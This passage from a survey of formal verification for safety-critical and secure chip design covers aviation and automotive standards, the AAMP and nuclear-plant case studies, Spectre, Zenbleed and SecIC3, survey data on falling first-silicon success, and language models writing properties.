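Formal methods are therefore one choice among several at the two highest levels. *Advanced Verification Methods for Safety-Critical Airborne Electronic Hardware* (Butka, 2015), a study for the FAA, reports that most companies choose elemental analysis because automatic tools exist for it. The FAA accepts measurements of which lines and branches of the RTL the simulations ran, but warns that these measurements do not show whether the requirements have been fully tested.

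Certification records probably understate how much proof aviation companies use. Butka found that they often do more verification than they claim credit for, since a tool can be useful to engineers without meeting the regulator's conditions for tools. Verification Academy's *Understanding Formal Methods for Use in DO-254 Programs* says that project teams also fear extra scrutiny if they mention formal methods, and that certifiers are uneasy about a technique few of them know well. Verification Academy belongs to Siemens, which sells formal tools, so it has an interest in removing these doubts. But its complaint that Appendix B is out of date is fair, since bounded model checking was about a year old when DO-254 appeared and IC3 came more than a decade later.

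A revision of DO-254 is under way. RTCA's *SC-243, Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH) Development Assurance* describes a committee set up in 2024 to determine whether the standard needs an update and how extensive it should be. RTCA's partner EUROCAE lists a new edition, ED-80A, as a draft. Aircraft software already has a separate supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which has greatly improved the prospects for using proofs as certification evidence, according to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*.

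### What the car standard recommends

Carmakers and their suppliers follow ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018. It grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. For each task, the standard lists methods in a table and marks them as highly recommended, recommended or neither at each level.

For software units, ISO 26262 recommends formal verification at ASIL C and D and makes no recommendation at A and B. Its table for verifying a hardware design lists reviews, safety analyses, simulation and prototypes, but not formal verification. A company may use a method outside the tables if it explains why the method satisfies the requirement, so a chip maker can submit a proof at any level. Part 11, on semiconductors, gives guidance and adds no requirements.

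### Rockwell Collins's AAMP processors

Rockwell Collins, an American maker of aircraft electronics, designed the AAMP family of low-power processors for civil and military aircraft. In the 1990s, with NASA funding, it worked with the research institute SRI International to prove that the microcode of two of these processors was correct. *Applying Formal Verification to a Commercial Microprocessor* (Srivas and Miller, 1995) presents the first project as a test of whether such proofs could scale to industrial systems.

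The engineers described each processor by hand in the language of PVS, a theorem prover, and proved that the microcode for an instruction had the specified effect. Miller (2012), in *Lessons from Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, gives the results:

| | AAMP5 (1993–94) | AAMP-FV (1994–95) |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | about 500,000 | about 100,000 |
| Instructions | 209 | 80 |
| Instructions proved | 11 | 57 |
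| Hours per instruction | 308 | 38 |

At the first rate, the remaining 198 instructions of the AAMP5 would have taken more than 30 person-years. Miller attributes the eightfold drop in effort to experience and reuse, but part of it came from the AAMP-FV being a much simpler processor. Rockwell Collins never manufactured the AAMP-FV, so nobody could check the proofs against errors in real chips. On the AAMP5, the engineers found one real error while writing the model, and the proofs exposed two more that someone had planted.

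A later proof, for the AAMP7 chip, did become part of a certification. The AAMP7 runs several programs in separate partitions, and its microcode controls which partitions may pass data to which. If this separation holds, an aircraft maker can put a critical program and a minor one on the same chip and examine each only as strictly as its own level requires. The military can likewise keep secret and unclassified data on one chip.

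Greve, Richards and Wilding (2004), in *A Summary of Intrinsic Partitioning Verification*, state the separation as a theorem about any two states s and t of the processor and any segment of memory, `seg`. In simplified notation it reads:

```
current(s) = current(t)
∧ seg is the same in s and t
∧ every segment in sources(seg) ∩ owned(current(s)) is the same in s and t
⇒ seg is the same in next(s) and next(t)
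```

Here `current` is the partition now running, `owned` gives the segments that belong to it, and `sources(seg)` gives the segments that the policy allows to influence `seg`. Suppose that partition A is running and holds a secret, that the policy lets nothing flow from A to B, and that `seg` belongs to B. For two states that differ only in the secret, the third condition is true automatically because no segment of A is among the permitted sources. By the theorem, `seg` ends up the same whatever the secret was, so A cannot leak data into B's memory, and a fault in A's program cannot corrupt that memory.

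Greve and colleagues proved this with the ACL2 theorem prover for a model of about 3,000 lines, which covered all the microcode that runs with memory protection switched off. Like the microcode, the model treats memory as one long row of addresses that can only be read or written. This made the proof much harder, but it let outsiders compare the model directly with the microcode. In March 2004 a team from the National Security Agency (NSA) made this comparison, which took most of its time. The team could check the proofs by rerunning ACL2, which took about four hours.

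In May 2005 the NSA certified the production version, the AAMP7G, to process unclassified and top-secret information at the same time, and the proof met the formal methods requirements. *Using Formal Methods in a Security Certification* (Wilding, 2006) says that the model matched the microcode line for line. People checked this match by reading, whereas AMD had used a program to translate its RTL into ACL2. The proof assumed that the circuits executing the microcode were correct, and the certificate covered secrecy, not flight safety.

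Rockwell Collins's later figures mostly come from software. In a rare direct comparison, on flight-control software for a Lockheed Martin drone, one team tested the logic that manages redundant sensors while another used model checking. Model checking took 40% of the total effort and found 12 errors, while testing took 60% and found none. The result supports using model checking on small control logic, but it comes from a software model of 23 subsystems and is weak evidence of the effort needed to verify a chip.

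### Nuclear plant control in Finland

Engineers can implement a nuclear plant's control logic as software on a processor or build it into an FPGA. In either case they first draw the logic as a diagram of connected blocks, such as AND gates, timers and memories. Since 2008 VTT, Finland's state research centre, has turned such diagrams into models and checked the models with NuSMV, an open-source successor to SMV.

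The Olkiluoto 3 reactor's protection system runs as software, while its priority system, which settles conflicts between commands to equipment such as pumps and valves, uses FPGAs. The Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, commissioned VTT to check selected functions of each system and how the two work together. VTT also worked for the owners of the Loviisa plant and the planned Hanhikivi plant.

Pakonen (2021), in *Model-checking I&C logics*, counts 66 confirmed design issues in these projects by 2020, with some issues in more than one of these groups:

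| Feature of the issue | Number |
|---|---|
| Safety equipment could start when it should not | 22 |
| Exact timing of events, within milliseconds | 20 |
| Wrong or badly timed action by an operator | 18 |
| Interaction between several control systems | 8 |
| Output stuck permanently in one state | 5 |

An unwanted start is hard to rule out by testing, since a tester would have to try every situation in which nothing should happen. With a model checker, an engineer only has to state a property such as "the pump starts only if there has been a demand".

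One of the issues was in logic that chose between a high and a low set point for a safety function. The operator was supposed to be able to switch back to the low set point when the temperature returned to normal. NuSMV found that if the operator pressed reset while the temperature was still high, the logic later disabled the reset without changing the set point. The high set point then stayed active until the temperature had fallen much further. The full model had 56 blocks and 6.6 × 10^13 reachable states, and each check took 5 to 15 seconds on a laptop processor.

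The consequences of the 66 issues ranged from a failed periodic test to the loss of a safety function. STUK called model checking very effective at finding defects that a test field or plant simulator might miss. It also found the minor defects useful for judging how well the developers worked. Pakonen's breakdown does not separate software from FPGAs, so it does not show how many of the 66 issues were hardware errors. The checks covered the diagrams, so they would have missed any fault that a synthesis tool or compiler added later.

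Model checking has become standard practice in Finland's nuclear industry. Pakonen's doctoral thesis, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025), reports more than a hundred issues found with the method, including some in railway projects. Pakonen attributes the method's slow spread to a lack of easy-to-use tools made for control engineers.

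In the United States, *High Assurance Rigorous Digital Engineering for Nuclear Safety (HARDENS)*, by the software company Galois, describes a demonstrator of the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The demonstrator contains a chip with three processor cores and some hardware components that Galois formally verified. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, calls the project a proof of concept and has drawn on it when considering how designers could produce evidence of correctness as they work.

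### Proving that a random fault does no harm

A correct design can still fail. A particle from space can flip a stored bit, or a wire can wear out. Safety standards therefore also require engineers to show what happens after such a random fault. ISO 26262 uses several measures, among them the single-point fault metric:

```
metric = 1 − (rate of dangerous faults that nothing catches ÷ rate of all faults)
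```

Both rates refer to the safety-related hardware. The reference target is 90% at ASIL B, 97% at ASIL C and 99% at ASIL D. If a block has 10,000 stored bits and all are equally likely to flip, at most 100 of them may be dangerous and unprotected at ASIL D.

Engineers usually sort the bits by fault injection, in which they run a simulation, flip one bit and check whether the outputs go wrong and whether an alarm goes off. Flipping each of the 10,000 bits at 100 different moments takes a million runs. Even then, a bit that did no harm in 100 runs might do harm in another.

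For many bits, a model checker can determine whether a flip is dangerous. If no path of wires leads from a bit to a safety-related output, the bit is harmless and the tool needs no search. For the others, the tool compares two copies of the design with the same inputs, as in sequential equivalence checking, and flips the bit in one copy. It may choose any clock tick for the flip, so a proof covers every moment and every input. If the tool decides 7,000 of 10,000 bits, at 100 runs per bit, 300,000 runs remain instead of a million. For a dangerous flip, it also gives engineers a counterexample that shows how the flip reaches an output.

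Whether a fault is dangerous depends on the safety requirement. In the earlier example arbiter, a flip of the stored bit `last` cannot cause a double grant, because the safety proof covered both values of the bit. But a flip can break a stricter requirement that no requester waits more than one tick. Suppose both requesters request access and requester 1 wins, which sets `last` to 1. If a particle then flips `last` back to 0, requester 1 wins again and requester 0 waits for two ticks.

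A designer could protect the bit by storing it twice and raising an alarm when the two values differ. The tool then proves the following property, where `_f` marks the signals of the copy with the flipped bit:

```
assert property (@(posedge clk)
  (gnt0_f == gnt0 && gnt1_f == gnt1) || alarm_f);
```

The alarm has to stay on once triggered. After the next grant, both stored values agree again, but the faulty copy is now out of step with the good one, and its grants keep differing from the good copy's. If the alarm switched itself off, the tool would return this sequence as a counterexample. The proof also assumes a single flip. A particle that changed both stored values at once would go unnoticed.

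This kind of check cannot replace a search for design errors, because it only compares the design with a copy of itself. If an arbiter always favoured requester 0, both copies would do so, and the property would still hold. Redundancy has the same limitation. Three identical circuits with a majority vote can mask a flipped bit in one of them, but if the RTL is wrong, all three will make the same mistake.

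Proof is especially useful for hardware whose purpose is to survive faults because, as Butka points out, a tester can see whether it works only by making something fail. The case study by Miner and colleagues concerned such a design, the shared bus over which processors exchange messages in NASA's SPIDER computer architecture. The team developed the bus to level A with the FAA's support. All working processors had to see the same messages in the same order, even if a limited number of parts inside the bus had failed. The hardest faults occur when a broken part sends different values to different receivers, for example one altitude to one processor and another to its neighbour.

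The team could not cite service history because the bus was new, and nothing outside the bus could mask a design error inside it. It therefore chose formal methods from Appendix B, adapting published proofs to prove the bus's algorithms in PVS, and planned conventional checks of the detailed design. The FAA accepted the plan in principle but put off judging some of the verification until it had more detail. According to NASA slides, the proofs guaranteed recovery from ordinary temporary and permanent faults but not from a massive disturbance, and laboratory tests checked the proofs' assumptions.

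VTT has also added failures to its nuclear models, but of whole units instead of bits. Early attempts made the models too complex to check. Safety systems usually have several identical channels that vote, so Pakonen and colleagues at VTT and Aalto University let just one channel fail and used symmetry to cover the others. With some further simplification, modelling failures this way added almost nothing to the running time on models from real projects.

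### Qualifying a model checker

A regulator that accepts a proof must also trust the program that produced it. DO-254 treats design tools more strictly than verification tools because a faulty synthesis tool can put an error into a chip, while a faulty model checker can only miss one. Verification tools may need qualification only at levels A and B.

Even there, a company can avoid qualifying the tool if it checks the tool's output independently. The FAA says this check must cover all the errors that the tool might fail to detect. Miner and colleagues took this route for every tool because they lacked the resources to qualify any. A company can instead cite the tool's history if it supplies data showing that the history is relevant and credible. If neither is possible, the company has to qualify the tool, for which the FAA accepts DO-330, the aviation guidance on software tools.

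Proofs are hard to check independently. Butka recommends checking formal results by simulation, since nobody has verified the step from an English requirement to a precise property. Simulation can expose a property that is wrong in common situations, but it cannot confirm a proof for cases it never reaches. Certificates like those in the Hardware Model Checking Competition come closer to an independent check, but they cover only the model that the tool built from the RTL, so someone still has to check that translation.

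Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a tool by whether its malfunction could introduce or miss an error, and by how likely other steps in the project are to reveal the malfunction. The two ratings give a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. A tool at level 1 needs no qualification. At levels 2 and 3, a company can qualify the tool using evidence from earlier projects, an assessment of the vendor's development process, tests of the tool, or development under a safety standard. The same model checker can therefore have different levels in two projects. Thorough simulation after the proofs may well reveal an error the model checker missed, but a team that replaces simulation with proof loses that safeguard.

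### Safety projects in the industry surveys

Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017), which closes a report on a 2016 survey of chip and FPGA projects, compares projects that worked under a safety standard with those that did not, and finds that a process adopted for safety does not necessarily ensure quality. It measures quality by respins for chips and by serious bugs that reached production for FPGAs. Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Verification Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success* reports the same conclusion from the 2020 survey, but only for FPGA projects.

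Neither survey shows that the standards are ineffective or harmful. Both reports note that safety features are often complex and make a design harder to verify, so the safety projects may have started with more difficult designs. Companies also choose their markets, and respondents self-reported whether their project followed a standard. The safety group combined aircraft, cars and medical devices, which have different rules.

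The measures of quality, respins and bugs found after production, are also a problem. A team that makes brake controllers may pay for a respin to remove a bug that a toy maker would leave in, and a team that looks harder for bugs after production will report more of them. Neither measure counts accidents, which safety standards exist to prevent. A chip with a bug can still be safe if another part of the system detects the failure in time.

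The two groups may also have worked in much the same way. A large majority of the verification engineers and managers Butka asked said they would verify a safety-critical chip with the same process as any other, only raising the coverage targets and testing more thoroughly for abnormal conditions. If that is true of the survey's respondents, the comparison is mostly between different products and different amounts of paperwork, and it provides little evidence about whether more proof would have made the chips better.

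## 2018–2026: Flaws the proofs did not cover, and the fall in first-silicon success

A proof covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down. In January 2018 security researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that read secret data from ordinary processors. Both attacks work even when the processor computes every result correctly, so even a complete proof of correct results would not have stopped them.

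### How a correct processor can leak a secret

A fast processor predicts which way a branch in a program will go, executes instructions along the predicted path, and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. The discarded work should be invisible, because a program can read only the registers and memory that the instruction manual describes. But any data that the discarded instructions loaded stays in the cache, so the next load of that data takes a few dozen clock cycles instead of a few hundred.

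Spectre abuses code in the victim's program, such as:

```
if (x < length)
    y = table[array[x] * 4096];
```

The attacker first supplies valid values of `x`, so that the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed. The attacker then supplies an `x` that points beyond the array to a secret byte, with the value 83, for example. While the processor is still fetching `length`, it predicts that the check will succeed, reads the 83 and loads entry 83 × 4096 of `table`. When the check fails, the processor discards `y`. The attacker then times a load from each of the 256 entries that the code could have touched, and the fast one reveals the 83.

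In a Meltdown attack, the attacker's own program, rather than the victim's code, loads a byte that belongs to the operating system. Vulnerable processors blocked the load, but only after passing the byte to the next instructions, which had time to leave the same kind of trace in the cache. Sturton's *Hardware is the New Software* lists Spectre as affecting almost every modern processor.

Neither attack contradicts the theorems that Intel and Arm proved. Intel proved that each Core i7 microinstruction returns the right result for the data it receives, which remains true during these attacks. Arm's properties check each instruction as it finishes, so they don't cover the cancelled instructions, which never finish. Neither set of properties covers how long a load takes or what it leaves in the cache. Faulty specifications had also let errors past the Core i7 proofs, but here the missing requirement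 concerned the whole processor.

A short property would have been enough to exclude Meltdown: a load that fails its permission check must not pass data to any other instruction. AMD said its processors already behaved this way and that Meltdown did not affect them. Spectre is harder to exclude, because processors are supposed to load data ahead of a check and would be much slower if they did not. Excluding it requires the property that a secret may not influence anything an attacker can measure.

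### Comparing two copies of a design

Non-interference, the formal version of that requirement, holds if any two runs that differ only in the secret look the same to an observer. An ordinary safety property applies to one run at a time, so a model checker cannot test non-interference directly. The usual solution is to build a self-composition, a larger circuit made of two copies of the design. Both copies get the same public inputs but may have different secrets, and the tool proves that their observable outputs always agree. *SecIC3* (Tan, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2026) traces this construction to work by Barthe and colleagues. The separation theorem for Rockwell Collins's AAMP7 processor also compared two states that could differ in a secret.

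A small multiplier shows what the check can find. It multiplies a public number by a four-bit secret, handling one bit of the secret per tick from the lowest upwards, and stops early when only zeros remain. With `_a` and `_b` marking the two copies, the check is:

```
assume property (@(posedge clk) pub_a == pub_b);
assert property (@(posedge clk) done_a == done_b);
```

The tool can choose 1 as the first secret and 8 as the second. The first copy finishes after one tick and the second after four, so the assertion fails even though both products are correct. An attacker who can time the multiplication learns how many bits long the secret is. If the designer removes the early stop, both copies always take four ticks and the property holds.

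In 2019 Mohammad Fadiheh, Dominik Stoffel and colleagues used a two-copy check to find a new kind of timing leak in a variant of Rocket, an open-source processor that executes instructions in order. Many people had assumed that only more complex processors, which execute instructions out of order, had such leaks.

A design can fail a timing check because of intended behavior. All ten designs that Tan and colleagues tested leak through timing if the tool may choose any input. A cache, for example, is supposed to respond faster when it holds the requested data. The engineer has to state which inputs or instructions must take constant time and prove the property for those alone. A cryptographic program can then use only those instructions on its secrets.

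### Why a second copy costs so much

Two copies of a design with n stored bits have 2n bits, so the number of possible states is squared. For 40 bits, it rises from about 10^12 to about 10^24. The number of reachable states depends on how much the secret can make the copies differ. Two copies of the earlier three-bit counter always move together and reach six pairs of values. If a secret input can pause the counter, the copies can get out of step and reach all 36 pairs.

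IC3, the model-checking algorithm that builds an invariant from many small clauses, has a related problem, although it does not list these pairs. To prove that the outputs agree, it usually has to prove that many internal registers agree, and a single clause cannot express that two registers are equal. Each bit needs two clauses, one to exclude 1 in the first copy with 0 in the second, and one to exclude the reverse. The version of Rocket that Tan and colleagues used has about 4,500 stored bits, so proving every pair of registers equal this way would take about 9,000 clauses.

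SecIC3, which Tan and colleagues published in January 2026, makes two changes to IC3. The first uses symmetry. Because the copies are identical, swapping them in any reachable state gives a state that is also reachable. Whenever the tool finds a clause, it can therefore add its mirror image without a new search.

The second change adds one bit for each pair of registers, which is 1 if the two differ. A single clause requiring this bit to be 0 replaces the 128 clauses needed to state that two 64-bit registers are equal. Standard IC3 could also use these bits but often failed to. SecIC3 looks for clauses that contain the same register bit from both copies and tries to substitute the new bit. If a clause allows several substitutions, the tool can try them all together in one solver query, or one after another. It can also search for every largest combination that works, which can take up to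 2^m queries for m substitutions.

Tan and colleagues built SecIC3 on two existing tools, ABC and rIC3, and allowed an hour for each proof. The table compares the faster of the two original tools with the fastest version of SecIC3. The stored bits include both copies.

| Design | Stored bits | Original tools | SecIC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer multiplier | 530 | 2.7 s | 0.1 s |
| Modular exponentiation | 132 | 0.6 s | 0.3 s |
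| Greatest common divisor | 38 | 7.1 s | 0.8 s |
| Floating-point adder | 488 | 249 s | 44.8 s |
| Secure enclave with encryption | 2,866 | 92.1 s | 1.9 s |
| Cache | 718 | 970 s | 44.0 s |
| Sodor processor | 4,004 | 1.5 s | 0.4 s |
| Rocket processor | 9,026 | 4.0 s | 1.8 s |
| Floating-point multiplier | 512 | 14 cycles only | 15 cycles only |
| Floating-point divider | 836 | 62 cycles only | 103 cycles only |

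SecIC3 was 2 to 49.3 times as fast as the original tool on the eight designs it proved, and 16.5 times as fast on average. That average overstates the speedup a user could expect, because Tan and colleagues took the best of 14 settings for each design, and a user would not know in advance which to choose. Some settings were slower than the original tool. ABC proved the cache in 1,419 seconds, but with the new bits and no symmetry, two of the three substitution strategies ran out of time. Tan and colleagues recommend always using the new bits and symmetry together.

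SecIC3 also proved no designs beyond those that plain rIC3 could prove. It helped ABC prove two more, but no version could prove the floating-point multiplier or divider. The two processors were quick to verify partly because the properties were narrow. For Sodor, the engineers allowed only simple arithmetic instructions and excluded branches, so the result does not cover Spectre. A check for Spectre has to assume that the program would leak nothing on a processor without speculation, and that assumption is itself a non-interference statement. Tan and colleagues leave that case to future work.

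### Planted security bugs

*HardFails* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2019) tested how many security bugs existing methods would find. Researchers from two universities and Intel assembled 31 bugs in PULPissimo, an open-source chip design with a small processor and several peripherals. They planted most of them, modelling many on published vulnerabilities, and the rest were already in the design. In a competition, 54 teams looked for bugs, mostly by reading the RTL and running simulations. Dessouky and colleagues then tried to find the same bugs with JasperGold, a widely used commercial model checker.

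| Found by | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Both the teams and the model checker | 8 |
| The model checker only | 7 |
| The teams only | 11 |
| Neither | 5 |

(Dessouky and colleagues' text credits one team with two of the seven bugs in the second row.)

One of the bugs that only the model checker found was in the debug unit, which should open only after the user enters the correct 32-bit password. The circuit compared only 31 of the 32 bits. A random guess would pass the faulty check about once in two billion tries, so random tests would hardly ever reveal the fault. A model checker can find it easily, because the property to check is that the unit opens only if all 32 bits match.

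The model checker found 15 of the 31 bugs, although Dessouky and colleagues knew what each bug was when they wrote the properties. They managed to write properties for only 17, so the model checker's success depended mostly on whether anyone could express the requirement as a property. It found 60% of the bugs that let a program gain privileges and 67% of those that made the chip unusable, but only 17% of those that leaked secrets.

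The tool found a bug in logic with 2.1 × 10^96 states, yet it missed one in a single module of 303 lines, where a program could write to the interrupt registers without being in secure mode. It ran out of memory and crashed when Dessouky and colleagues loaded the whole chip, so they had to choose which modules to include for each property, and a wrong choice could hide a bug.

Some of the missed bugs are hard to describe as violations of an RTL property. One was the use of an insecure hash function, which a circuit can compute correctly. Another was an encryption key stored in unprotected memory. On a real chip, firmware decides which addresses are protected, so the RTL alone does not show whether the key is safe. An engineer would have to verify the firmware and hardware together, or assume that the firmware protects the address and check the firmware separately.

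Dessouky and colleagues also describe two timing leaks in Ariane, a larger open-source processor. In one, accesses to forbidden memory and to nonexistent memory raised faults after different numbers of clock cycles, so a program could learn which addresses were in use. In the other, data fetched in privileged mode stayed in the cache after the processor returned to an ordinary program. They argued that commercial tools could not express such properties, which left only manual inspection. That is truer of the tools they used than of model checking, because checking two copies of the design together turns a timing leak into an ordinary safety property. Tan and colleagues later proved such a property for a small cache. But Dessouky and colleagues estimated that the first leak in Ariane involves at least seven modules, and two copies of all of them would be a much larger problem.

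### Zenbleed, a flaw that fuzzing found

In July 2023 Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, published Zenbleed, a flaw in AMD's Zen 2 processors. He found it by fuzzing, or running huge numbers of randomly generated programs and watching for wrong behaviour. To recognise a wrong result without a reference model, he ran each program twice, once normally and once with extra instructions that forced the processor to finish each step before starting the next. Both runs should end with the same register values.

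The flaw involved an instruction that sets the upper half of the wide vector registers to zero. Zen 2 marks the upper half as zero instead of writing zeros, and frees the storage for other instructions. If the processor has executed this instruction because of a wrong branch prediction, it undoes the instruction by removing the mark. By then another instruction may already have put its own data in the freed storage. The register then contains that data, which can come from another program, or even another virtual machine, on the same processor core. An attacker could read about 30 kilobytes per second from each core.

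Unlike Spectre, this flaw plainly violates the instruction manual, because a register changes although no instruction has written to it. Properties like Arm's, which compare the registers before and after each instruction, would cover it. A more local property would require that the processor never reassign storage that a register may still need. Either could have exposed the flaw if the tool had been able to search far enough.

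Formal verification of the unit that assigns storage would probably have found the flaw. The failure needs a wrong prediction, an undo and a new instruction that takes the storage in between, all within a short time. A tool working on the unit alone can produce that sequence directly, as IBM's tool did for the laboratory failures on POWER7. The engineer would still have had to include the undo logic in the model.

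### The fall in first-silicon success

Individual flaws do not show whether chip projects as a whole are becoming more reliable. The only long-running data on that question comes from surveys that Siemens commissions from Wilson Research Group. The surveys ask engineers how many manufacturing rounds their last project needed.

Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* puts first-silicon success at 30% to 33% in every survey from 2010 to 2020 except 2018's, when it was 26%. Siemens (2016) reported a little over 30% for that year's study. The figure fell to 24% in 2022, according to Siemens' *Part 12*, then to 14% in 2024 and 5% in 2026.

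| Survey | First-silicon success | Source of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | just over 30% | industry lists |
| 2018 | 26% | industry lists |
| 2020 | 32% | industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | industry lists |
| 2024 | 14% | sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | sample provider |

Formal verification spread during the same period. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that 35% of chip designs used formal property checking and 32% used automatic formal checks, apparently in 2022. Siemens' *Part 9* reports that property checking had grown by 4.2% a year since 2012 and automatic checks by 6% a year, which implies shares of about 23% and 18% in 2012. First-silicon success therefore fell after a decade in which the use of both methods had grown by half or more.

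These adoption figures are a poor measure of how thoroughly a team used the tools. A project that used proof on one arbiter counts the same as one that replaced simulation with proof on a whole cluster. According to SemiWiki, about half of the reported use consists of ready-made checks, which do not prove that a block does its job.

### What the survey can measure

The 2024 figure is harder to interpret because the survey changed how it recruited respondents. According to Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, the organisers recruited up to 2022 from industry lists, including Verification Academy's own members. From 2024 they used a company that supplies survey participants and screened them for relevant experience. Verification Academy says that this probably brought in more people with responsibility for whole systems, and advises against exact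 comparisons across the change. However, its 2024 report, *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*, describes the sample of 597 as coming from several acquired industry lists, which is hard to reconcile with the other account.

The change in the survey does not account for the whole fall, because the drop from 32% to 24% came before it and the drop from 14% to 5% came after it. Only the drop from 24% to 14% spans the change. The survey's FPGA figures moved much less over that interval. The share of FPGA projects with a serious bug in production was 84% in the previous survey, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Verification In Crisis*, and 87% in 2024. If the new respondents were more pessimistic, the FPGA figure would probably have changed more too.

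The latest drop is also unlikely to be due to chance. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 320 participants who worked on chips and 284 who worked on FPGAs. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is about 16 people, and the margin of error from random sampling would be about 2.5 percentage points either way. Even if only half of the 2024 participants worked on chips, the margin for that year would be about four points, well below the nine-point drop.

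A margin of error covers only random variation, though, and other differences between the samples could be larger. The 2026 sample leaned strongly towards processors, graphics chips and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. Respondents also skipped some questions unusually often in 2024, while non-response in 2026 was mostly below 5%. The *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020) reported 1,492 participants and a margin of error of three points.

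Siemens also has an interest in how people read the results, because a fall in first-silicon success is an argument for buying better tools. Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* uses the fall to introduce Siemens' own formal products, and gives the drop from 32% to 14% as 53%, when it is 56%. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* quotes a Siemens executive on the decline and also covers the company's new tools. However, the organisers left Siemens' customer list out of the 2024 sample to reduce bias, and Siemens states that the 2026 study does not establish the cause of the decline. I know of no independent survey to check the results against.

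### Causes other than logic errors

A chip can need a respin for reasons that no check of its RTL would catch. Siemens noted a jump in respins due to power problems in 2016. In 2020 respins due to errors in analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals, rose sharply and stayed high in 2022. The most advanced chips, those at 7 nanometres or below, accounted for only about 16% of the analog cases. Nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million gates had needed an analog respin.

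Logic errors remained the most common cause of respins throughout. However, the journalist Peter Clarke reported in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that in 2024 their share was stable or falling while yield, reliability, safety and security problems became more common. The 2026 study also lists firmware, power, clocking and timing as contributors. Siemens's summary gives no percentages for these causes, and a respin can have several, so the summary does not show how much of the fall in first-silicon success each one explains.

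A proof can also miss logic errors because the specification was wrong or changed late. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Frank Schirrmeister of the tool vendor Synopsys attributes 70% of respins to design errors caused by specification changes. A proof against the old specification would still succeed. *Verification In Crisis*, whose author's company sells formal verification services, goes much too far in claiming that timely use of formal methods could have prevented all respins due to logic errors.

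### Does formal verification not help, or has complexity outrun it?

As more projects used formal verification, fewer succeeded on first silicon. The simplest reading is that formal verification does not help, but the figures for large designs are weak evidence for this. *Verification In Crisis* reports that about half of the chip projects with more than 10 million gates use property checking, and that only 13% of designs between 10 million and a billion gates succeed first time. Companies use proof more on large designs because those are harder, so high use and low success would occur together even if every proof prevented a respin.

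First-silicon success can fall even when proof prevents errors, because a chip succeeds only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all projects have a serious logic error, 40% have some other serious problem, and the two are independent. Then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, succeed. If proof halves the share with logic errors but the share with other problems rises to 80%, then 0.75 × 0.2, or 15%, succeed. Without proof, 10% would have succeeded. The survey's headline figure is therefore not enough to determine whether formal verification prevented errors.

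However, Peter Clarke reports that projects in the 2024 survey that used formal verification and other advanced methods had fewer respins. This is weak evidence too, because the comparison doesn't separate formal verification from the other methods, and companies that can afford formal specialists also tend to have more experienced designers and better simulation.

Siemens prefers the explanation that chip complexity has grown faster than verification can handle. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* argues that formal properties can pass and software can boot, and the product can still fail because of interactions between hardware, firmware, power and workload. This fits Spectre, the HardFails key in unprotected memory, the wrong protocol between two clusters of the Core i7, and the growing list of causes other than logic. But "complexity" is a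 loose term, and chips also became much more complex between 2010 and 2020, while the success rate stayed near 30%, so the explanation needs to include something that changed around 2020.

Several other changes may have contributed to the decline. Matt Graham of the tool vendor Cadence says in *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some companies went from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough people. Some large chip makers now plan for as many as four respins, so a project can go as planned and still count as a first-silicon failure. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* finds the decline most pronounced among carmakers, cloud providers and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. Advanced designs alone are unlikely to explain the decline, since Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures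 Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* argues that there are too few of them. New design practices may matter too, since Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants in 2026 used AI beyond pilot projects.

Telling the two readings apart would require records for each project that link every respin to its cause and to the part of the chip where the error was. The records would also have to show whether engineers had fully proved each block's properties, proved them to a limited depth, run only ready-made checks or relied on simulation. If proof does not help, fully proved blocks should have about as many errors in silicon as simulated blocks of similar size and difficulty. If proof helps but chips have become complex faster than engineers could extend it, the proved blocks should have few errors, and the respins should come from unproved blocks, interactions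 between blocks and problems outside the logic.

Comparing blocks within one chip would avoid many of the differences between companies, since the blocks share a budget, a schedule and a factory. The blocks would still differ, because engineers tend to prove the ones they consider riskiest or easiest to specify. Intel's comparison of the Core i7's clusters came close to this approach, but lacked published figures for the clusters that relied on simulation.

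The Siemens survey could provide part of the answer if its organisers published each project's responses. Researchers could then compare projects that used formal verification with others of the same size and type, counting only unplanned respins due to logic errors. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Data Atlas* (2026) presents only selected findings in charts, which do not allow that comparison. Even the full responses would not show which blocks the engineers had proved, so the strongest test would still need the companies' own bug records.

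## 2023–2026: Language models that write properties and helper assertions

Chip teams reported to Siemens in 2026 that they use AI for many kinds of work. In formal verification, the newest tool is the language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and can write English and code. Researchers and chip companies have used language models mainly to write properties and helper assertions.

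A wrong helper assertion cannot produce a false proof as long as the tool proves each helper before relying on it. Suppose a language model proposes that the three-bit counter never reaches 5. The model checker finds that it does, and the engineer discards the assertion and loses only a little time.

A wrong property has no such safeguard. Suppose an arbiter must serve every request, but a language model writes a property that requires only that no grant comes without a request. An arbiter that never grants anything satisfies this property, so the model checker returns a valid proof even though the chip hangs.

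### Early tests of generated properties

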